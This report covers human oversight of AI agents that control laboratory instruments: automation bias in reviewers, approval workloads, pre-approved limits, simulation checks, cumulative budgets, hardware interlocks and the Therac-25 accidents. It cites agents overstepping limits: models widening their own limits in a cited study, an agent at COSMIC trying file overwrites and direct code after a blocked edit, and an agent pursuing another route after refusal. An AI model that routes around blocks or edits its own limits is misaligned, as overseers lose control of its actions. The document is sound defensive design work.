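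*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of five such studies, with a pooled odds ratio of 4.89 (95 percent confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). If that ratio applied to a radiologist who normally misreads 20 percent of images, wrong advice would raise the figure to about 55 percent. Explaining the AI's output did not significantly reduce the effect.

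Training in AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment.

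Some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary human error, because people and models can make the same mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9 percent of cases. Physicians who never saw the suggestion gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 40.4 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

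People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In a laboratory, rejecting correct advice would lead to idle instruments and lost samples rather than broken instruments.

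*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. Approval can still help, but it is much more valuable when the reviewer has information the agent lacks than when both have seen the same things. A chemist, for example, may know what is in the vessel when the agent doesn't.

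### Looking for something rare

In most of these medical studies, the advice was wrong in between a third and half of the cases. A useful laboratory agent should be wrong much less often, but people are worse at finding errors when they are rare. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

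The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. After a long run of harmless suitcases, they dismiss shapes they would otherwise have questioned. They may also stop searching sooner. The effect appears in radiologists and airport screeners as well as in students. Experiments suggest that it is stronger when people are told after each item that they were right, because they learn from this feedback that targets are rare. A reviewer whose approved commands keep working learns in much the same way that bad commands are rare.

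Most remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

These experiments used pictures, and reading a command is a different task. A similar effect seems likely with approvals, since Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, but the exact percentages can't be assumed to apply in a laboratory.

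### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of wrong requests, about the rate in Yan's experiment, would let through two every five days on average. At the 13.6 percent catch rate that Anthropic measured, more than four would get through in that time. If the reviewer also refused 6 percent of the correct requests, as Yan's participants did, they would reject about 12 sound commands a day.

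The laboratory could group the requests. Ten groups of 20 give the reviewer ten decisions a day, one of which contains the error, so the reviewer finds something wrong in one decision out of ten instead of one in 200. At 15 seconds each, 200 requests take 50 minutes, and the same 50 minutes would allow five minutes for each group. This helps if the 20 commands belong together, such as the steps of one synthesis, because the reviewer can then notice that heating starts before stirring. Twenty unrelated commands in a list mostly invite skimming. (A group that covers a whole series of experiments amounts to limits approved in advance.)

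The agent could also ask for approval less often. Suppose 160 of the 200 requests, such as turning on a lamp, would do little harm if wrong, and the other 40 could ruin a batch. If errors are spread evenly, a fifth of them are among the 40 serious requests. The table shows the result over 25 days, in which the agent makes 25 wrong requests, five of them serious. All the catch rates except the first 60 percent figure are guesses about how the reviewer might respond.

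| What the reviewer sees | Decisions a day | Wrong requests caught | Serious errors that run | Minor errors that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 200 | 60% | 2 | 8 |
| Every request, when tired | 200 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Ten lists of unrelated commands | 10 | 40% | 3 | 12 |
| Ten coherent procedures | 10 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| Only the 40 serious requests | 40 | 60% | 2 | 20 |
| Only the 40 serious requests, with more care | 40 | 80% | 1 | 20 |

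If the reviewer still catches 60 percent of serious errors, asking less often saves time but doesn't stop more of them. The reviewer may use that time to check the remaining 40 requests more carefully and so catch more errors, but this isn't guaranteed. In another group in Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules first and then faced 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved a larger share of the unwanted actions they saw.

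The Singapore Consensus notes that Microsoft argues for asking a person to approve only actions with a high impact or an uncertain result. For programming agents, much of the reduction in approval requests has come from confining the agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Code's requests by 84 percent by letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment where they can do little harm. A laboratory can do the same for analysis and simulation, but not for commands that operate a real furnace.

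### What the reviewer needs

For the heated reactor, a poor request would be "Optimise temperature of reactor 1. Approve?" A better one would give the exact change, from 60 to 80 °C, with the same dated readings and known gaps as a good recommendation. It would also predict the result, such as "Expected: 80 °C within ten minutes, no change in pressure."

The equipment's current state matters because the same command can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this by having language models, rather than people, review matched pairs of programming commands. The request and command were identical within each pair, but only one version did damage. When the models judged the text alone, they blocked both the dangerous commands and the harmless ones. Giving them predictions of a command's effects reduced the damage but not the needless refusals, while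 showing them its actual effects reduced both. Laboratories can rarely try a command before approving it, but they can show the reviewer current readings, and some equipment may allow a small trial step. If the readings change before the command runs, the approval should lapse.

When the agent states the result it expects, the reviewer can question that prediction. The software can also compare the prediction with the outcome and hold the next command if the pressure rises. The agent has to write the prediction beforehand, because it could probably explain almost any result afterwards.

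A person approving a dangerous or expensive step needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The chemist could scan the barcode on the solvent bottle before heating beyond 70 °C, and look at the mixture before adding the expensive second reagent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged across three models from other companies or model families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. A rating from another model is weaker evidence than a look at the bottle, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

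The wording of a warning can matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that made mistakes on one kind of pattern. In the first phase, people who had read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time misclassified 13 percent of those patterns. The figure was 20 percent for people who had read that it was right 80 percent of the time, and 29 percent for people given no such information.

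Reviewers also need time and the power to refuse. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on healthcare AI, cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A student who has to explain every refusal to an impatient supervisor lacks that authority. Silence should count as a refusal, so that a request doesn't run just because the reviewer is away.

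Refusing a command, like withholding one, should also rule out other ways to get the same effect, such as using a heating bath to reach 80 °C. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and was unsure whether it still respected the intended boundary.

A second reviewer may help, but less than if the two reviewers' misses were independent. In that case, two people who each catch 60 percent of errors would together catch 84 percent. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study that found two-person crews just as prone to automation bias as single pilots. The second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's answer. The same article cites evidence that holding people responsible for accuracy can reduce the bias, as can teaching them about it and urging them to verify.

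### Measuring the check with planted errors

A laboratory can measure what share of wrong requests its reviewers catch by planting some among the real ones. Ordinary work doesn't reveal this rate, because the laboratory may never find out about the errors reviewers missed. The software has to mark each planted request internally and discard it even if the reviewer approves it, so that it never reaches the equipment. Airports use a similar system, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners as soon as they spot one.

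Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T, and students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and came with feedback. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was larger when the planted targets matched the real ones more often, so it may not extend to unfamiliar errors. A laboratory should therefore plant mistakes that its agent could plausibly make, such as a temperature above the solvent's boiling point, a stale reading or a correct value sent to the wrong reactor.

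Planting four errors a day among 200 real requests would raise the share of wrong requests from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. If reviewers caught 12 of the 20 errors planted over five days, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent. The laboratory should also record the time of day and how many requests the reviewer had already handled, because an average can hide a drop from catching most errors in the morning to almost none by five o'clock.

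The reviewers should know that the tests exist, and the laboratory should use the results to adjust the workload before it blames anyone. The measured catch rate can then replace the assumed 60 percent when calculating whether a review is worthwhile. If reviewers catch only three of 20 planted errors, the laboratory should treat the commands they approve as almost unreviewed, and either cut the number of requests or withhold the dangerous ones until the rate improves.

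## Letting the agent act within limits approved in advance

A reviewer who can't check 200 requests a day may still be able to decide carefully, once each morning, what the agent may do until evening. The agent can then act within those limits without waiting for anyone, but a mistake in the limits can affect every command that follows.

The University of Toronto's system lets its agent choose which sample to measure next, but the agent must use one approved method. Duke University and the University of Maryland went much further and let an agent write its own control programs, which software tests in a simulation before they run on the equipment. Limiting an agent to a few approved options makes its actions easier to check but leaves less room for inventive work.

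### One approval for 28 samples

At the start of a Toronto campaign, the researcher explains what the experiment is for and the agent drafts the limits. The researcher sees these limits on a card, including the maximum number of injections. Each injection sends a tiny amount of one sample through the instrument. Nothing runs until the researcher clicks "Approve". The software then checks each request against the approved limits, which the agent can't change.

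In Liu and colleagues' dye experiment, people prepared the plate by hand. Its 28 wells held each oxidant system at four doses, plus four controls. The campaign used 20 injections, and another 12 took place outside it, mostly before the approval. The researcher told the agent to measure every well, but the agent chose the order and decided which measurements to repeat. It also flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed, and neither gave usable data.

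The researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes. If every command had needed approval, somebody would have had to answer 13 requests during that time, or about one every 39 minutes.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, all within the first 52 minutes. One was the attempt to inject before the researcher had switched on agent execution. Three requests were for wells already in the queue, and three repeated an identical call. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed, two conflicted with another session on the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The software gave a reason each time, and the agent changed its approach.

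These refusals show that the checks can catch ordinary mix-ups. They don't test the more important limits, because the agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget. A laboratory that copies the design should make such requests itself, with a simulated instrument, and confirm that the software refuses them.

The check on identical calls would also have missed the problem with bubbles at Genentech, because Claude changed the settings between attempts. A cap on attempts per well would have stopped the repeated attempts.

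Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new requests and keep the agent from resuming when results arrive, but let the current injection finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement, but a heater would need a stop that also changes what the equipment is doing.

### A limit changed by hand

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 so that every well would be measured. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's database record and bypassed the approval step.

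The researcher had a good reason, and the campaign needed only 20 injections. But the episode shows that the approved limit was a number in a database, and that the software would enforce whatever number was stored there. If the agent's account could edit the same record, the agent could raise its own budget. Liu and colleagues intend their agent not to have this power, and they report no attempt by the agent to change the limit. Any laboratory with a similar system should still check which accounts can edit its limits.

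The missing amendment form was part of the problem, because people with a good reason to change a limit will usually find a way around a system that doesn't let them. An amendment should take a few seconds and record the old value, the new value, the person and the reason. Otherwise, someone investigating an accident may find that the system allowed 30 injections when the approval was for 20.

### How the budget affects the search

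Since the researcher wanted every well measured, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent chooses wells sensibly when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with the same agent, based on Claude Opus 5. A simulated instrument returned the stored measurement for each well the agent chose. With a budget of one or two injections, the agent never identified the best condition. It succeeded in two out of three campaigns with four injections, and in every campaign with eight or more.

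The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign in the runs with budgets of 8 to 24 injections.

Random order is a weak baseline, though. The best well held the highest dose of potassium permanganate, so measuring the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached it by the sixth injection without a language model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with simple rules or standard optimisation methods. The agent's interpretation of the data may be harder to replace. The agent identified the product, which chemists later confirmed with a synthesised reference sample, and noticed an impurity that inflated the weakest results.

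With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection. This was a single run, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous budget can make an agent less selective and that the approved objective should specify whether the researcher wants a quick answer or complete coverage.

### Checking a program before it runs

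The system that Wang and colleagues described in June 2026 requires a digital token to authorise each call the agent makes. The token matches the exact contents of that call, so if the agent later changes a single number in its script, the token no longer matches. This closes a gap in ordinary script approval, where someone may approve "run calibration.py" and the file may change before it runs.

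Software can issue a token by itself if a script passes two checks. It first scans the text for forbidden instructions, then runs the script in a simulator. *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022) explains how the simulator replaces the drivers for real devices with simulated ones, so the same script can run without touching the equipment. The simulation lists every frequency, voltage and switch setting the script would use, and the software compares each with that device's limits. One value out of range blocks the whole script. If the simulator is unavailable or gives no clear result, the software also blocks the script and refers it to a person.

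That person can then issue a token by hand. In adversarial tests, the system enforced its intended limits without obstructing normal calibration. The tests also showed that it needs strengthening before it could resist a determined attacker.

The ion experiments took place at Duke. The Maryland test used the real control hardware but no ion signals, so it showed that the software can be moved to another laboratory, but not that the agent can calibrate a second experiment. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, nevertheless describes the system as running on live trapped-ion experiments at both sites.

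### Where the agent needed help

The operator gave the Duke agent details of the equipment and short prompts, such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion", and the agent used them to build its five-stage calibration. Its first cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a faster one, the agent rewrote it to take 19 milliseconds, with a similar result. The operator also had to ask for more measurements at each point and a stricter test of how well the curves fitted. By the end, the ions' shared motion was close to the lowest energy that quantum mechanics allows.

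The agent needed more help with magnetic noise from the power line. Its correcting waveform extended the life of the ion's quantum signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. Starting each measurement at the same point in the power-line cycle gave about 1,500 microseconds without a waveform, so the main benefit of the correction is that measurements can start at any point in the cycle.

The agent first adjusted the strength and timing of the whole waveform. The improvement levelled off because the coil and amplifier shifted each frequency by a different amount, so no single delay could cancel all the shifts. The agent kept refining the same two settings and repeatedly declared that it had finished. It moved on to correcting each frequency separately only with the operator's guidance. The operator also caught errors in the curve fitting that would have made the result look better than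 it was.

Wang and colleagues later asked the same model several of these problems as separate questions, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that the model had the knowledge but couldn't recognise that its approach was exhausted. That is plausible, although a well-posed question already contains part of the answer, and the evidence comes from one campaign. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* reports a similar case from a simulated search for better control pulses. The agent got stuck after 14 experiments, and a single instruction to consult the literature led to the largest gain of the search.

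Limits on voltage or power do not stop a stalled search, because every command in it is allowed. A laboratory could also limit the number of rounds without improvement to, say, ten, after which the software pauses the agent and alerts a person to check the search. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler first step, in which a poor fit automatically prompts the model to reconsider its method in a fresh conversation.

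### Programs that react to measurements

The simulator contains no ions, so it can't predict the detector's readings and always reports a count of zero photons. Suppose a script raises the laser power if the detector counts more than ten photons. In the simulation the power never rises, so the higher setting doesn't appear on the list. On the real equipment, the detector may count 15 photons, and the script may then send a power setting that nobody has checked.

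Testing every possible path soon becomes impractical. A script with ten yes-or-no measurements can have 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and one with 20 can have more than a million. A loop that continues until a signal appears has no fixed number of paths. The automatic approval therefore covers only scripts whose commands don't depend on the detector's readings. The software rejects scripts when it recognises such a dependence, but it may miss some.

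This restriction had little effect on the Duke calibrations, which fix every setting before the first measurement. But it excludes experiments that have to react within a sequence, such as those that reset an ion only when necessary.

Another option is to check each command when the program sends it, since the actual value is known by then. Osprey, the agent framework behind the beamline agent at the Advanced Light Source, can compare each new value with a minimum, a maximum and a largest permitted step, and can also mark a channel as unwritable. This works well for a magnet that moves every few seconds, but trapped-ion sequences need nanosecond timing, which leaves no time for an ordinary program to check each command. A check during the run can also stop an experiment halfway and leave the equipment in an awkward state, whereas a simulation rejects the whole script before anything moves.

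### Permitted experiments that make no sense

The Duke software's simulator models the electronics but not the physics of the ion, so the software would approve a script that scans a laser for hours at a safe power over frequencies where the ion doesn't respond.

The objective can also be wrong. In the Toronto experiment, some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made far less of the product than permanganate. If the researcher had approved the objective "use up as much starting material as possible", the agent could have respected every limit and still recommended the wrong reaction. No software check would have caught this, so the objective deserves at least as much attention from the researcher as the numerical limits.

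PhysKit, the toolkit for physics experiments, freezes the goal and the scoring program once the user has approved them, so that the agent can't make the task easier for itself. The first experiment uses a configuration with a known result, to confirm that the whole chain works. PhysKit also checks the quality of each new measurement before scoring it. With these precautions, an agent ran 151 experiments on a real nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer in 20.8 hours, taking it from uncalibrated to a frequency precision of about 1 hertz.

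A laboratory could extend the idea by having the software insert a known sample after every tenth measurement. If the result drifts too far from the expected value, the software pauses the campaign. At worst, the agent wastes ten measurements instead of a whole night's worth.

### Setting the limits

Limits work best if the software blocks by default. It should reject unlisted commands and incomplete requests. It should also reject every command when the check itself fails, a case that is easy to overlook. Osprey's published code, which may have changed since, blocks a command that breaks a limit, but if the check hits an unexpected error, the code logs a warning and sends the command anyway. Sending it keeps a minor software fault from interrupting work at a large facility, but blocking it is usually safer when an agent works unattended.

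The checks should also run outside the agent. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes a system for analysing materials with an ion beam, in which a separate program limits movements, the number of scans and which operations are allowed. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent and the instrument controls run on different computers. The checking software accepts one job at a time, but the agent can analyse data while it waits. A person must approve any change to the control code.

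PhysKit's developers set limits at levels the equipment can sustain rather than at its absolute maximum. A search for the best setting often ends at the edge of the allowed range and may stay there for hours, which could damage an amplifier that can withstand full power only briefly.

A range for each setting doesn't rule out every unsafe action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* also recommends limits on speed, exposure, the rate of commands and dangerous combinations of states. Such limits for the ethanol reactor, where the agent may choose any temperature between 20 and 70 °C, might look like this (the numbers are invented).

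| What the limit covers | Example | What the temperature range alone would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a change | At most 5 °C per command | A jump from 20 to 70 °C |
| Time between changes | At least two minutes | Ten steps of 5 °C within a second |
| Combinations | Heating only while the stirrer runs above 200 rpm | Heating an unstirred mixture |
| Time at a value | At most four hours above 60 °C | Slow decomposition overnight |
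| Number of changes | At most 40 a night | Endless heating and cooling |

The first two limits depend on each other. A maximum step of 5 °C hardly slows an agent that can send ten commands a second, but with two minutes between commands, going from 20 to 70 °C takes at least 18 minutes.

Limits on the number or rate of commands can also block a command needed for safety. If the agent had used all 40 of its changes and then detected rising pressure, the software would block its command to turn off the heater. The software should therefore always allow commands that make the equipment safer, and should never count them towards a limit.

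### A harmful total

Limits on single commands can miss harm that builds up over many commands. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computing, where an agent with permission to restart a service restarts it so often that nobody can use it. The paper distinguishes between limits on a value, on the amount in one action and on the total across all actions.

The same can happen with a chromatograph. The Toronto method pumps 0.6 millilitres of solvent a minute for seven minutes, so each run sends about 4.2 ml to a waste bottle. Suppose the bottle has room for another 200 ml, and an agent may run approved samples with the approved method but has no limit on their number. It starts at six in the evening and begins a run every 15 minutes until eight the next morning, which makes 56 runs:

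56 × 4.2 = 235 ml

The software is right to approve each run when considered individually. But the bottle overflows during the 48th run, which starts at 5:45, and by eight about 35 ml of flammable solvent is on the floor.

A limit of 30 runs prevents an overflow if the pump stops between samples, since the runs then use 30 × 4.2 = 126 ml. But the pump may keep running between samples to keep the instrument ready. Each 15-minute cycle then uses 15 × 0.6 = 9 ml, and 30 cycles use 270 ml. The bottle overflows soon after 11:30 p.m., in the 23rd cycle, even though the agent is still well within its limit.

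The limit should therefore apply to the solvent. If the laboratory wants to keep a fifth of the free space in reserve, it can set a budget of 160 ml, which covers 17 cycles of 9 ml. The software should also count solvent from everyone who uses the instrument. In Toronto, 12 of the 32 injections took place outside the campaign and didn't count towards its limit. That was fine for a campaign limit, but their solvent went into the same waste bottle. A sensor that measures the level in the bottle would be better still, because it would also reveal arithmetic mistakes.

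Lost messages can also make the count wrong. If the agent requests a run and gets no reply, the instrument may still have accepted the request. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends checking with the service that runs the job before resending the request. The software should also deduct the run from the budget when it sends the request, and restore it only if the instrument confirms that the run never started.

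### Changing limits and ending approvals

Only people should be able to change the limits. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested software agents outside the laboratory and found that models often widened their own limits to fulfil users' requests. A check run when changes were saved blocked every such change. An agent can still propose a new limit and explain why it needs one. A person then enters the value through an account the agent can't use.

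When the limits change, earlier approvals may no longer be valid. The Duke system stores scripts that have passed simulation, so an identical script can skip it. Suppose a script runs a laser at 80 percent power under a limit of 90, and the operator later lowers the limit to 60 because a lens is damaged. The script can still run at 80 percent until the operator removes the stored approval by hand. Wang and colleagues decided against simulating every script again after each change because it would be too burdensome during routine tuning.

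The software could instead store the highest value a script uses on each device along with the approval. When a limit changes, it would compare the stored values with the new limit, which takes almost no time, and cancel any approval with a value above it. Checking a limit on the combined power of several lasers would still require a new simulation, since the lasers may not all reach their highest power at the same time.

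Approvals by people also need to expire. In the Duke system, a token issued by a person stays valid across sessions until it is used up or somebody revokes it. For a reactor, an approval should expire at the end of the shift or when anyone changes the sample or solvent, whichever comes first.

A new limit also applies only to later commands. If the reactor is at 70 °C and the chemist lowers the maximum to 60 °C, the software will refuse any new request above 60 °C, but the controller will keep the reactor at 70 °C until it receives another setpoint. Whoever tightens a limit therefore has to check the current settings and lower any that exceed it.

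## Protection that does not depend on the agent

Software that checks an agent's requests can stop only the commands that pass through it. The heated reactor could also overheat because a chemist turns the knob on the controller, because an old script is still running on another computer, or because the relay that switches the heater sticks in the "on" position, which can happen without any command. The last barrier between the heater and the ethanol therefore has to respond to the physical danger, whatever caused it.

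*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform built on this principle. The team has been testing it since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, an experimental station at the Advanced Light Source. Its agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, can read devices, move motors and start scans. Commands can also come from on-screen buttons, scripts, analysis services and other agents, such as Claude Code on a scientist's own computer.

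Lightfall bases the agent's permissions on who is logged in, requires an operator to confirm large motor movements, and logs every call. Pandolfi and colleagues regard these checks as ways to reduce mistakes and keep people accountable, not as the main protection against damage or injury. The main protection comes from the device controllers, which have their own motion limits, and from independent hardware that controls radiation and access to enclosures. Both block unsafe commands from any source.

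One session at COSMIC illustrates the weakness of software checks. The agent tried to rename a label on a control panel, and a check blocked the edit. The agent then tried to overwrite the panel's file, and then to run code directly. Lightfall blocked both attempts, and the agent paused to ask the user what to do. Renaming a label is harmless, but the software needed a separate block for each route, and a programmer could easily have missed one. A single switch in the heater's power cable can cut off the heater, because electricity has no other route to it.

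### Four layers around the reactor

The first protection is the temperature limit in the controller itself. If the chemist sets a maximum of 72 °C, neither the agent nor a person turning the knob can choose a higher setpoint. If the controller has no log-in, the laboratory has to lock this maximum some other way. The limit restricts only the setpoint, so the liquid can still overheat. If the temperature sensor slips out of the vessel, it measures the cooler air, and the controller applies full power even though the setpoint is still a permitted 70 °C.

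An independent interlock protects against that failure. A second sensor in the vessel connects to a cut-out that disconnects the heater above 75 °C. The cut-out needs its own switch, because a stop signal to the controller would not turn off the heater if the controller's relay had stuck. It should also need a steady signal to keep the heater on, so that a broken wire turns the heater off. A coolant valve, by contrast, should open when it loses power. Only a person standing at the reactor should be able to reset the cut-out.

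An interlock protects only against the danger its designer had in mind. A cut-out at 75 °C suits ethanol but is useless for diethyl ether. The laboratory has to adjust the cut-out for each solvent or set it for the most volatile solvent allowed in the vessel.

Physical containment limits the harm if the heater stays on anyway. The reactor has a condenser and a relief valve, and a shield and a spill tray would help. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, notes that relief valves and rupture disks, which burst at a set pressure, work even if the whole control system has failed. The vent has to lead somewhere safe because ethanol vapour is flammable.

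A smaller heater may be the best protection. Ignoring heat losses, a 500-watt heater takes about half a minute to bring a litre of ethanol from 70 °C to its boiling point, while a 50-watt heater takes more than five minutes. With the smaller heater, heat losses may even prevent the ethanol from boiling. However, every normal warm-up also takes longer.

The emergency stop is for dangers that nobody anticipated, such as a crack in the glass. Somebody has to be there to press it, so it can't replace the automatic cut-out overnight. Like the agent's stop command, it should leave the reactor's stirrer and coolant running.

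An on-screen stop button works only if the software and network do, so it is not enough protection on its own. At COSMIC, the Lightfall agent built a control panel for moving samples between two chambers, with an emergency stop at the top. In the same session, it linked one motor's label to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and the scientist had to correct it. If an agent made a similar mistake with the stop button, people might not notice until they needed to use it.

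### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) attributes three deaths to the overdoses or their complications, including that of a man who already had terminal cancer.

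The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter then spread the rays evenly. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could give the patient a massive overdose of radiation. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL, the manufacturer, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

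In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after such a pause. Interruptions were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

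The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the same fault gave another patient at the clinic an overdose, and he died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which depended on typing quickly.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software added one to a counter each time it ran a set-up test, and skipped a check on the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

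After an earlier accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, redesigned that part and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. The company eventually added an independent check of the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler, Texas. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The hardware had kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance at the school.

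Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also object to blaming software alone, because AECL investigated early reports poorly and told the Tyler hospital it knew of no other overdoses. One person wrote the Therac-25's software in a low-level language with little documentation, and programmers now have far better methods. Even so, Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups. An AI agent increases the need for these backups because it can produce command sequences at least as unusual as the students' edits.

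### How often the cut-out has to act

The demand rate is how often a protective device has to act, usually given per year. Suppose the reactor's cut-out has to act 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and fails once in every 100 attempts. The expected number of dangerous events is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years

Now suppose an agent overheats the reactor ten times a year:

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one in ten years

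The cut-out is exactly as good as before, but the reactor has become 100 times more dangerous.

The second calculation also breaks the assumption that demands are rare. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such devices, sets the boundary between rare and frequent at one demand a year, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. Below that rate, a broken cut-out may do no harm for years, so engineers estimate the chance that it will be broken when it is needed. Above it, a failure can quickly lead to an accident, so they estimate how often the cut-out breaks.

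The two approaches can give very different answers, because "fails once in 100" may describe different faults. A relay might stick at random on one operation in 100. Or a sensor might break once in 50 years on average and stay broken until the laboratory's yearly test. That fault would go unnoticed for half a year on average, so the sensor would be broken 0.5 / 50 = 1 percent of the time. The table gives the expected dangerous events per year for each, assuming that demands come at random and that the laboratory repairs the sensor after an accident.

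| Demands a year | Relay that sticks at random | Sensor that stays broken until tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 |

The sensor breaks only 0.02 times a year, so it can't cause accidents more often than that. Analog Devices, which makes electronics for such systems, describes the same limit. The relay has no such limit in this example, and constant switching might wear it out and make it stick more often. Ten demands a year could therefore mean one accident in ten years if the relay is the part that fails, or one in 55 years if it is the sensor.

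Frequent demands are useful in one way, because each successful cut-out shows that the device still works. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, takes this into account and finds the division between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. But relying on an agent to trigger the cut-out is a poor way to test it, because the ethanol may boil if the cut-out is broken. The laboratory should test the cut-out with water in the vessel instead.

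These calculations suit relays and sensors, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Leveson argues that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a specific software flaw that leads to a serious loss. AECL estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy, but gave no justification. Guessing how often an agent will overheat a reactor would be just as unwise. The laboratory should instead count how often the cut-out acts.

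### Agents that find limits by hitting them

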